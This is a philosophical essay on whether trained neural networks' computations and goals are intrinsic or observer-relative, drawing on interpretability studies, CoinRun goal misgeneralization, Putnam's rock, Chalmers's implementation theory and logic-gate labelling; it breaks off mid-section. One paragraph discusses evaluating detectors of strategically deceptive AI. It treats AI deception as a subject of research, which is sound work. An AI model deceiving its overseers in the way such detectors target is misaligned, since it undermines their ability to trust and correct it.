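# Are the Goals and Computations of Trained AI Systems Intrinsic or Observer-Relative?

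## What does it mean to say that a goal or a computation is in the system or in the eye of the observer?

People who study trained neural networks describe them in words borrowed from programming and everyday psychology, saying, for example, that one network compares two numbers or that another wants a coin. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes such statements true. Some hold that a computation or a goal belongs to the system itself, much as its mass does. Others hold that it exists only relative to someone who describes or uses the system in a certain way. Trained networks are new cases for this argument, and researchers can read and alter every part of them.

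A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or the pixels of a game screen, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that define this arithmetic, and they stay the same after training. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with each input. No programmer chooses the weights. Training usually starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, either to lower a loss (a number that measures how far the outputs are from some target) or to raise a reward (a score for what the outputs bring about). When the outputs are actions, the system's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next.

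### Two claims about trained models

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) described how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with publicly available weights, compares two numbers. They gave it prompts that ended "The maximum of y1 and y2 is", with two-digit numbers for y1 and y2, and traced the activations through the network. On their account, the model encodes the size of each number along a direction in its activation space. One component copies the first number to the second number's position in the text, where the two encodings add together, so each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane. Some units then compare the numbers within small regions of the plane, and later units combine these local results into one signal.

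They checked this by inserting activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. This can make the model answer 3, which is in the same position as 60 was. The activations therefore carry the position of the larger number, first or second. If they carried the number itself, the model would have answered 60.

A model could give correct answers without comparing anything, because a long enough table of stored answers would produce them too. The claim that the model compares things is about its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure it uses to get from input to output. A network's activations are not labelled as steps such as "compare", so someone has to supply a mapping, a function that pairs states of the algorithm with states of the network, before anyone can check whether the two match.

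Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. Two of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two hidden units with activations

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

If the inputs are equal, the activations h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the inputs differ, one activation is positive and the other is 0. The mapping assigns a variable B the value 1 when h₁ equals h₂ and 0 when they differ. Under that mapping, this part of the network computes whether its two inputs are the same. If we swap the labels, so that equal activations count as 0 and unequal ones as 1, the same units compute whether the inputs are different, though no weight has changed. Under either labeling, the activations match when, and only when, the inputs match. Much of the dispute about computation is over whether that dependence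 is enough to determine which algorithm the network implements, or whether the labels also help determine it.

The algorithm also needs to be worded carefully. Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a circuit, a set of components that work together, in the older language model GPT-2. The circuit produced a two-digit number greater than the one already given when a sentence called for it. The same circuit also led GPT-2 to produce larger numbers on some sentences that called for smaller ones. And on "17YY is smaller than 17", where a larger number would have been right, GPT-2 repeated YY. Hanna and colleagues lean towards a narrow description of the circuit, as a dedicated mechanism that retrieves the right answer in familiar types of situation. One could also say that the circuit computes greater-than and that GPT-2 uses it in the wrong places.

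The example "It wants the coin" comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which earned it 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent reliably reached it. An onlooker would have said that it wanted the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ran straight past it to the end of the level, getting past the enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

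To conclude that the agent never wanted the coin and wanted to go right all along, we have to assume that it wanted something and that its behaviour on new levels shows what it wanted.

### Intrinsic, observer-relative, and in between

A property is intrinsic if a system has it because of its own make-up, regardless of its history, surroundings or observers. Mass is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the philosopher David Lewis's test: a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all of its intrinsic properties, wherever the duplicate is. Weight is not intrinsic, because a duplicate of an object on Earth would weigh less on the Moon. An intrinsic property can still involve relations among a thing's own parts. Having longer legs than arms is arguably one example. This matters for neural networks because any algorithm they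 run would consist in relations among their activations.

A property is observer-relative if a system has it only because someone interprets, uses or labels the system in a certain way. Being money is an example. A forger's atom-for-atom copy of a banknote is not legal money, and the genuine note would stop being money if everyone stopped treating such notes as money.

The philosopher John Searle did much to popularize the contrast between intrinsic and observer-relative features. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, quotes his example of an object made partly of wood and partly of metal. Its mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but its being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because it is one only if people use it, made it or regard it as one. Searle holds that people can still be right or wrong about observer-relative facts. Someone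 who doubts that a certain piece of paper is a ten-dollar bill, for example, can check. So even if computations turned out to be observer-relative, engineers could still be right or wrong about which program a laptop is running.

Searle counts as intrinsic anything that exists independently of conscious observers, so his definition includes more properties than Lewis's duplicate test does. For example, a hollow in wet sand is a footprint if a foot made it, but a hollow of exactly the same shape scooped out by the wind is not. Being a footprint therefore fails Lewis's test, but it doesn't depend on observers, since dinosaurs left footprints long before anyone could recognise one. Such properties are relational but observer-independent, meaning that they depend on something outside the system, such as its history, but not on anyone's interpretation. People tend to overlook them when the only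 options in a debate are "in the system" and "in the eye of the observer".

The word "relative" can also mislead, because something can be relative and still be a matter of fact. A passenger sitting on a train has a velocity of zero relative to the seat and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but no velocity independent of a frame of reference. Once the frame is fixed, the velocity is a fact that nobody made up. The frame need not contain a person (it could be defined by a boulder beside the track), and a rule of arithmetic converts the velocity in one frame to the velocity in any other.

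Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, point out that when people bet on a coin, nothing about the coin itself settles which side counts as heads. They contrast this with a triangle drawn on a pair of axes. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates of the corners but not the angles or the ratios of the sides.

Saying that a goal is relative to a frame leaves open whether it is relative in the way velocity is or in the way the "heads" side of a coin is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, needs a reference frame, meaning prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting. They call these choices arbitrary and leave a mathematical definition of such frames to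 later work. The likeness to velocity is so far only partial because there is no rule for translating between these frames.

### Thin evidence and missing facts

People who say that a model's goal is "underdetermined" may mean that the evidence doesn't settle what the goal is, or that the goal itself is indeterminate, so there is no definite fact to find. The number of people who crossed London Bridge on a given day in 1700 is an example of the first, since there was a definite number but nobody will ever learn it. Baldness can be an example of the second, because whether a man with thinning hair is bald may have no answer even after someone has counted every hair. Better experiments help only when the problem is a lack of evidence.

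When the evidence for a description of a policy is thin, further experiments can sometimes improve it, because at least some rival descriptions predict different behaviour in conditions that an experimenter can create. The coin-seeking agent is an example. In the original training levels, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" all predicted the same behaviour. Moving the coin distinguished the first description from the other two. Langosco and colleagues then ran further tests to distinguish going right from going to the wall, and the results favoured going right.

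Experiments may not settle every disagreement about what a system's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want cheese or want to stave off hunger. An experimenter can replace the piece and see whether the mouse goes after the new one. But a description of the goal can always be made more detailed, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any general method can distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. At some point, the remaining descriptions may differ only in wording.

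The same uncertainty affects practical work. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that calling an AI system strategically deceptive requires claims about its beliefs and goals. They judge such claims difficult to establish for current language models at best, and "in the worst case possibly underdetermined". A deception detector needs correctly labelled examples. More evidence may eventually settle labels that are now uncertain, but an example has no correct label if there is no fact about what the model was trying to do in it.

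Disagreements about brains can nearly always be explained by ignorance, because nobody can record and manipulate every neuron. That explanation is weaker for neural networks because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, only computing power limits what researchers can measure and change inside them. The evidence is still incomplete, since no one can run a model on every possible input and the weights do not record how training produced them. But if two people agreed on a model's weights, behaviour and training history and still disagreed about its goal, it would be hard to see what further discovery could settle the matter.

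### Three senses of "goal"

Some of the disagreement about goals comes from the word, which people use in at least three ways.

Rajcic and Søgaard examine a predictive definition of goals by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a decision is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this" predicts the decision well. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random, whatever is going on inside either mouse.

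In a representational sense, a goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour toward it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine flexibly with other goals and with knowledge of the world. Psychologists test for this by changing the environment, for example by moving the water in a maze after a rat has learned the way to it. The rat should soon stop visiting the old spot if it is acting on a goal, but will keep going there if it is acting from habit.

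*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar division among philosophers' theories of desire. Representationalists say that a desire requires an internal representation with the right content and causal powers. Dispositionalists require only suitable dispositions. One version of dispositionalism, which counts dispositions to think as well as to behave, implies that language agents (programs built around a language model) can have desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

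In a selectional sense, a system's goal is what training selected it for, that is, the effect that explains why training kept the weights it did. The goal therefore depends on the system's history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the CoinRun agent. The accidental network would behave identically and have identical activations, so it would seem to share whatever goals the original has in the predictive or representational sense. But it would have no goals in the selectional sense, because no training had selected it for anything.

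These three headings lead to different answers about the agent that ran past the coin. "Go right" predicts its behaviour. The reward came from the coin, which gives at least some reason to say that training selected for getting coins, although the agent got them by going right. We can't tell from the behaviour alone what is represented inside the network, and there may be no single answer. Langosco and colleagues found that the component that chooses actions and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

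### The main positions

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, holds that computational states are "not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description", which requires an experiencing agent to divide continuous physics into meaningful states. Some critics of computation use triviality arguments, which say that under a loose enough definition, nearly every system implements nearly every computation. Three-place accounts include an interpretation or an interpreter in the definition of implementing a computation. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) stresses that changing the map between a system's states and a computer's inputs can change which computation one takes the system to perform.

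Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm when a suitably simplified version of its causal structure matches the algorithm's, both when the system runs normally and when someone intervenes on it. Ma and Kanai accept that the labels on a system's states are observer-relative, but hold that its causal organisation is not.

Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, whether a system has a goal depends on whether its behavior can be usefully predicted by treating it as an agent with that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can claim to be objective, and Abel and colleagues conclude that any such measure presupposes a frame of reference. Representationalists reply that a goal is a state inside the system, which is either present or absent. Another view is that training gives a network functions in the way natural selection gave the heart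 its function, which would make a model's purpose a fact about its history. Searle would disagree even about the heart, because he holds that it intrinsically pumps blood but that calling pumping its function presupposes that survival is a value.

One can answer the question differently for computations and for goals. For example, one could hold that the comparison of numbers is a fact about Qwen's causal structure, but that attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent is only a convenient way of predicting where it will go.

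## Why would anyone think that a rock computes?

The idea that a rock computes comes from a plausible definition of computing, now known as the simple mapping account, which goes back to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. Under this definition, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that whenever the system is in a state corresponding to one stage of the computation, it goes on to a state corresponding to the next. Physical systems pass through vastly more states than any program has, so the mapping usually matches a group of physical states to each computational state. In a memory chip, for example, many different arrangements of electrons count as a 1. The definition doesn't limit which physical states can be grouped together.

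The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives an example of how easily something counts as computing under the simple mapping account. A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A simple device switches between 0 and 1 at every step. If we match T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just as the device does. By that account, the rock has performed the device's computation.

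In the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water in the sun might have the functional organisation of a human being (Shagrir, *The Nature of Physical Computation*, 2022). So much happens among the molecules in "Hinckfuss's pail" that some of it could, by chance, match a human program for a moment. This is awkward for computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to run the right program, because the pail could then briefly have a mind. Putnam, an early functionalist who later turned against the view, offered a proof that doesn't rely on chance.

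### Putnam's construction

Putnam gave the proof in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the proof and then argues against it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam starts with automata that take no input. His example has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, so over seven steps it goes ABABABA.

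Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Then define two larger states:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

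b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock is in state a for the first minute, b for the second, and keeps alternating through the seventh, giving the sequence abababa. If we match a to A and b to B, the rock implements the automaton. We have to assume that the rock never repeats a physical state, because a state that occurred in both the first and second minutes would have to count as both A and B.

The same method works for any ordinary object and any pattern of states. For an automaton that goes through the states ABCABCA, we would put s₁, s₄ and s₇ in one group, s₂ and s₅ in a second, and s₃ and s₆ in a third. Putnam concludes that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs.

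If a result like this held for all computations, it would undermine computer science as well as functionalism. Programmers work hard to replace slow algorithms with faster ones, but as Shagrir points out, a rock would already be running both at once, along with every other algorithm that solves the same problem.

Many people first object that a and b aren't real states of the rock, since s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ have nothing in common except that Putnam grouped them together. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that the physical states in a group must resemble one another. Chalmers doesn't rely on this requirement because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that could rule out Putnam's. Engineers also group states that have little in common physically, such as a 1 on a magnetic disk and a 1 in a memory chip.

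### Searle's wall

Searle's version is better known and much looser. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because somewhere among its moving molecules there is a pattern with the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running any program. Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir describes one that Jack Copeland later supplied. Copeland showed that for any algorithm and any object with enough distinguishable parts, some way of labelling the parts turns the object into a run of that algorithm. The proof relies on letting the labels move, so that different parts of the wall can count as the same memory register at different moments.

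Putnam argued that if a rock implements every automaton, then implementing the right one can't be what gives a person a mind. Searle also argued against computational theories of mind, but he went further and concluded that nothing, whether a brain or a laptop, computes except relative to an observer who interprets it as computing.

The further conclusion that computation is observer-relative doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. If a mapping from the wall to WordStar exists, it exists whether or not anybody has thought of it, so one could equally conclude that running WordStar is an objective but trivial property of the wall. Searle also needs the premise that nothing in a system favours one of its many mappings over the others, so only a person's choice can single one out.

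Even someone who grants that premise can deny that computational descriptions are trivial. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, Curtis-Trudel argues that there can be principled reasons for using one kind of description even when others are also true of the same system. We can count a pile of playing cards as fifty-two cards, four suits or one pack, but that doesn't make counting pointless. On this view, though, the laptop differs from the wall partly because of our reasons for describing it in one way, and most of Searle's critics wanted the difference to lie in the laptop itself.

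### Requiring the right "what ifs"

The most common reply is that the simple mapping account covers only what a system happens to do. Chalmers argues that implementation also depends on what the system would do. If it were in a state corresponding to A, however it got there, it would have to move to a state corresponding to B. Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways.

First, the rock's transitions were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have gone into a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that being in a determines that the rock will go into b, but his argument uses information about what the surroundings do to the rock during the next interval. Chalmers objects that this comes close to assuming the result.

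The second failure of Putnam's construction is that it leaves out transitions that never took place. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, and a rule that C leads to D. A run of ABABABA never reaches them, so the construction matches no physical states to them, and nothing about the rock makes it true that it would go from C to D. Putnam has reproduced one trace of the automaton, meaning the sequence of states in a single run. This differs from implementing the automaton in the way that a record of a chess game differs from a program that plays chess.

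Causal accounts also require the system's earlier state to cause the later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's rock fails this requirement too, because being at temperature T doesn't make a rock warm up to T+1. The sun warms it, and in the evening the same rock at the same temperature would cool down.

These demands block Putnam's theorem as he stated it, since an arbitrary rock no longer implements an arbitrary automaton. But they don't rule out a claim about traces. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) falls back on this claim in reply to Chalmers, arguing that over a finite stretch of time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Bishop's result is hard to deny, but a trace is much less than people usually mean by an algorithm. Hindupur and colleagues put activations from one run of Qwen into another to test what the model would do in a situation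 that neither original run contained, and a trace of either run doesn't show that.

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, objects that the causal demand rules out the original case of computing, a person working with pencil and paper. He takes a tiny Turing machine (an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape) whose rules turn 01100 into 01110, and writes out the tape at each step. No line on the page causes the next one. He produces each line by using his understanding of the rules, through a causal process that nobody can trace and that need not resemble the rules. Yet anyone can see from the page that the computation is correct. Schweizer concludes that computation is not intrinsic to physical systems and that we adopt a "computational stance" toward them when doing so is useful.

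An answer can be drawn from what Chalmers says about Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person follows a program's rules by hand. He says the marks on the paper depend on one another in the right way, through the person who writes them. Likewise, Schweizer would have written different lines if he had started from a different tape. The lines on a printed copy of his page don't depend on one another in this way, so it seems right to call the copy a record of a computation.

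### A clock, a dial and a notebook

Chalmers then shows that this reply to Putnam is weaker than it looks. He proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even under the stricter definition. Here a clock is any part that reliably goes through a long series of different states regardless of what happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in.

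Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j. Take an automaton in which A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. With the dial at 1, match [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A, and so on. This covers the actual run. For the states that the run never reaches, use another position of the dial, and match [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to D, [3, 2] to C, and so on. Now the "what ifs" come out true. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through CDCD, and the clock makes each step reliable. (The clock must never run out of new states, or the last one would have no successor, but Chalmers thinks that most continuous systems probably contain such a clock.)

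Clocks and dials are common. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a dial, since a mark on a rock will do. So the counterfactual requirement blocks Putnam's theorem, but a theorem nearly as strong still holds. Chalmers attributes this to how little structure automata have when they take no input. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat, as a wind-up toy does.

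A machine that takes input can branch, meaning that what it does next depends on the input. A clock ticks the same way whatever the input, so a clock and a dial are no longer enough. But Chalmers finds that adding another simple part, an input memory, restores much of the result. An input memory ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, like a notebook in which the system writes down everything it receives.

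Chalmers compares two automata that always output 0. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number it has received is prime. We can give a box that implements the first automaton a dial and a notebook that records its inputs. We then map each possible content of the notebook to the state the prime-tester would be in after those inputs, and use the dial to cover any states that no input leads to. This mapping holds for every sequence of inputs, including those the box never receives, so the box also implements the prime-tester. Chalmers writes of this result that "it seems that we are stuck with it".

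Any system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. Putnam had made a similar claim. He accepted that a rock lacks the right inputs and outputs for most automata, but held that any system with the right inputs and outputs for an automaton implements it, whatever happens inside the system. If he were right, saying that a network runs one algorithm rather than another with the same outputs would add nothing to a description of its behaviour.

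Whoever writes out the mapping, not the box, has to test the number for primality, because they need to know which state the prime-tester would be in. Copeland objects to all such mappings on these grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his view, in a genuine computational description we fix the mapping first and then use the computation to find out what the system will do. With the rock and the box, someone starts with the computation and divides the system into states that fit it.

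### States with separate parts

Chalmers's own solution is to give the states internal structure. Each state of a finite-state automaton is a single label, whereas a computer's state consists of the contents of many memory cells. He therefore defines a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values such as [S¹, S², S³]. Its rules give the next value of each part of the list, which may depend on the current values of all the parts and on the input. A system implements this automaton only if it has a separate physical region for each part and would follow the rules from any combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

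Such an automaton can compute no more than an ordinary finite-state automaton can, but it is far harder to implement by accident. Suppose each of three regions has a notebook that records the region's own past and the inputs. The next value of the automaton's first part will usually depend on the second and third parts, but the first region's notebook contains nothing about them, so the mapping fails when we recombine the regions' states. We can repair it by having every region record the contents of all three notebooks at each step, but then each notebook triples in length every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as it was at the start. Realistic computations have many more than three parts, so their notebooks would fill the known universe even sooner.

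This keeps the theorems about clocks, dials and notebooks from applying to any system that could physically exist, and it is also Chalmers's answer to Searle. The molecules in the wall may pass through a sequence that someone could match to WordStar, but they almost certainly lack parts that would affect one another as WordStar's parts do, and whether they have such parts does not depend on an observer.

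The definition still has two problems. The impossibly large notebooks satisfy it, and Chalmers thinks they shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. The definition may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move a program's data from place to place, so a part of the program has no region of its own. But if we drop the requirement of separate regions, we return to the earlier definition, which the notebook satisfied.

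The second difficulty is pressing for neural networks. In Qwen, the size of a number corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction can involve many units, and the same units can contribute to other directions. A definition that requires a separate region for each variable would therefore exclude many of the algorithms that researchers report. Researchers need some weaker kind of independence, and a recent theorem about neural networks concerns what happens if they put no limit on the mapping.

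### Everything computes something

Philosophers call the view that everything computes pancomputationalism. In its unlimited form, every system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones, while in its limited form, every system performs at least one. Putnam and Searle argued for versions of the unlimited view. Chalmers rejects the unlimited view but accepts the limited one, because everything has some causal structure and any system implements at least a one-state automaton.

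If the unlimited view were true, nobody would learn anything from hearing that a machine runs a particular program. The limited view allows a laptop and a rock to perform entirely different computations, but it still implies that everything computes, so calling the brain a computer is no discovery. Its defenders reply that the explanation always came from the claim about which computation a system performs. Anderson and Piccinini (2017), in *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, think the limited view amounts to little more than the observation that physical processes have some causal similarity to the most primitive computing processes.

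Gualtiero Piccinini wants to exclude the rock altogether. He has proposed a list of what a good account of physical computation should achieve, which Wiggershaus, in *Implementation-as*, gives as five desiderata:

- It should be at least partly a matter of fact whether a system computes.
- The right things should compute and the wrong things should not. (Piccinini counts these as two, which makes six in his own list.)
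- A system's computations should help to explain what it does.
- The account should allow for computations that go wrong.
- It should distinguish kinds of computing system, such as analog and digital.

Chalmers's account does well on the first and third, but it implies that rocks compute and has trouble explaining how a computation can go wrong. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, its causal structure at that moment still matches some computation, so on a purely causal account it has correctly computed a different function.

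Piccinini's mechanistic account deals with both problems by appealing to what a system is for. *Review of Physical Computation* quotes his definition of a computing system as a mechanism "whose teleological function is performing a physical computation". To perform a physical computation is to manipulate something according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the thing is made of, so voltages or cogwheels would work equally well. Rocks and hurricanes don't compute because their parts have no functions. The faulty calculator has the function of adding but fails to perform it.

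This blocks both limited and unlimited pancomputationalism, but it also suggests that computation isn't intrinsic. In a comment on the blog post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini explains that these functions are contributions to the goals of organisms. A perfect duplicate of a laptop in a universe without organisms would then seem not to compute anything. Computation would be relational, and whether it was also observer-independent would depend on whether functions are. Searle would say they aren't, since he thinks that even the heart's function is relative to our values.

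Testing an account by whether it excludes rocks is also somewhat circular when its author built it to exclude them. Shagrir observes that the examples people start with, of things that compute and things that don't, largely determine the account they end up with. He tolerates a modest pancomputationalism.

### Equal information

In their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Piccinini and Neal Anderson look for a test that does not rely on functions. Their robust mapping account, summarised in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, keeps the mapping but adds a condition they call physical-computational equivalence. Each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its corresponding computational state.

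Putnam's rock fails because its states are too informative. If we know only that the automaton is in state A, we can tell that B comes next but not how many steps have passed, whereas if we know that the rock is in a physical state from s₅, we can tell that four steps have passed and two remain. In a real flip-flop circuit, the same voltage stands for 1 each time, so we can't work out the step by measuring it. The clock and dial fail for the same reason as the rock. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book faults a construction modelled on Chalmers's for this reason too, and classes it as a merely "weak" computational description. The notebook should also fail, since it contains the whole history of the inputs, while the prime-tester's state usually doesn't.

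The condition improves on the complaint about unnatural groupings because it replaces a feeling that s₁ and s₃ don't belong together with a calculation. Anderson and Piccinini hold that it also rules out limited pancomputationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue partly that even a computer chip's computational description omits much of the chip's microscopic causal structure, so having causal structure can't by itself amount to computing. If they are right, a physical fact that doesn't depend on any observer separates the laptop from the rock.

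They also argue that the condition determines what a system computes, but it is less clear that equal information is enough for this. The condition restricts which physical states can be grouped together, but it doesn't obviously restrict how we label the groups. In the small network from Geiger and colleagues, swapping the labels turns the two units' test for sameness into a test for difference. The swap moves no state from one group to another, so it can't change how much information a state carries. The same is true of a logic gate that one engineer reads as AND and another as OR.

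Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates the question of how a formal structure relates to a physical system from the question of what computation the system performs. She argues that each faces its own threat of triviality and needs its own answer. Chalmers can say that the two units implement both computations, since his definition allows a system to implement many. Someone who thinks that the units compute sameness and not difference needs a reason other than their causal structure.

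## Does computing require an interpreter?

Engineers build digital computers out of logic gates, small circuits that usually combine two inputs into one output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Which of these a gate computes can depend on how we label its voltages. In *Individuation without representation*, Dewhurst (2016) takes an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, as engineers usually have it, the gate computes AND, but if the labels are swapped, it computes OR.

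| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V is 1 | If 5 V is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 5 volts is 1, the gate computes AND. If 5 volts is 0, it computes OR.

The requirements that rule out Putnam's rock don't help us choose between AND and OR. The inputs cause the output, and each has its own wire. Every row of the table also gives a true counterfactual, such as "if the inputs had been 5 volts and 0 volts, the output would have been 0 volts." Under one labelling this becomes "1 and 0 give 0", which is right for AND, and under the other it becomes "0 and 1 give 1", which is right for OR. The two labellings group the voltages the same way and differ only in the names they give the groups, so any causal fact that supports one also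 supports the other.

Most gates change in this way. Of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs and one output, only four stay the same when we swap 0 and 1 throughout. Each of those four copies or inverts one input and ignores the other.

Looking at a larger circuit doesn't settle which labels to use either. Dewhurst describes a pair of gates, devised by Shagrir, that adds two binary digits. One is an AND gate and the other is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Together they give the two digits of the sum, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for 2. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same circuit computes a + b + 1 for inputs a and b, so 1 and 1 give 11, which is binary for 3.

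Shagrir also has a version in which higher voltages always stand for 1, but the function a gate computes still depends on how we group the voltages. One of its gates responds differently to low voltages (0 to 2.5), middle voltages (2.5 to 5) and high voltages (5 to 10). It outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. If only low voltages count as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. If low and middle voltages both count as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND.

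### Structure, function or content

Dewhurst replies that we can say what the gate computes without choosing between AND and OR. He compares the gate with its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only if both inputs are at 0 volts. Either gate could serve as an AND gate on its own, but anyone who put both into one circuit could tell them apart by their voltages. He concludes that the pattern of voltages is enough to identify the computation, and that AND and OR are interpretations we can add afterwards. For Shagrir's gate, the full pattern has three levels, and each two-level reading omits part of it.

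This makes computation a matter of physical structure, but makes it hard for two machines to perform the same computation. An adder with three voltage levels and an adder with two would compute different things, even though both add. Dewhurst accepts this and suggests that the two run the same algorithm but perform different computations. He admits that the argument might even imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, since their physical structures always differ somewhere, and he is unsure how best to respond. Fresco and Miłkowski argue in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* that he gives up computational equivalence too quickly.

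We could keep it by describing what the labellings share without mentioning volts. When the inputs to Sprevak's gate match, the output matches them, and when they differ, the output is always in one particular state. AND and OR both fit this description but XOR does not, and a gate that ran on water pressure could fit it too. The description doesn't distinguish AND from OR, but that may not matter much. "Both lamps are on" and "it is not the case that at least one lamp is off" report the same fact, the first using AND ("both") and the second using OR ("at least one").

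Coelho Mollo's *Against Computational Perspectivalism* defends a mechanistic account like Piccinini's, which appeals to what a system is for. A system's function can help determine how to group its voltages. Suppose Shagrir's gate is part of a device that should sound an alarm when two tanks are both nearly full, and only a high voltage triggers the alarm. That is a reason to group low voltages with middle ones, which makes the gate an AND gate.

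It is less clear that a function can settle the labels of Sprevak's gate. "Sound the alarm if both tanks are full" and "stay silent if at least one tank is not full" describe the same job, but the first suggests AND and the second suggests OR. The function itself may also depend on people. Coelho Mollo accepts that the functions of artefacts can depend partly on the intentions of designers and users, though he adds that there are facts about what those intentions were.

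Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* argues that what a system's states represent helps determine what it computes. His main argument is that some systems implement several automata at the same time, in the same space and even through the same physical properties, so something other than implementation has to determine which of them is the computation the system performs.

The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees. She holds that computational structures are real but that the content of mental representations is a "gloss", an interpretation that theorists add. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir objects that if content helps to identify a computation, and content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant outside facts are causal, such as how a change in voltage at a system's sensors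 affects its behaviour. These facts may support a claim about what the system represents, but in her view that claim doesn't determine what the system computes.

Even if Shagrir is right, computing may not require an interpreter. Content that a user assigns is observer-relative. If a state's content instead depends on what causes the state in the environment, that content is relational but observer-independent, and so is any computation that depends on it.

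### Two places or three

Chalmers treats implementation as a relation between two things, a system S and a computation C:

Implements(S, C)

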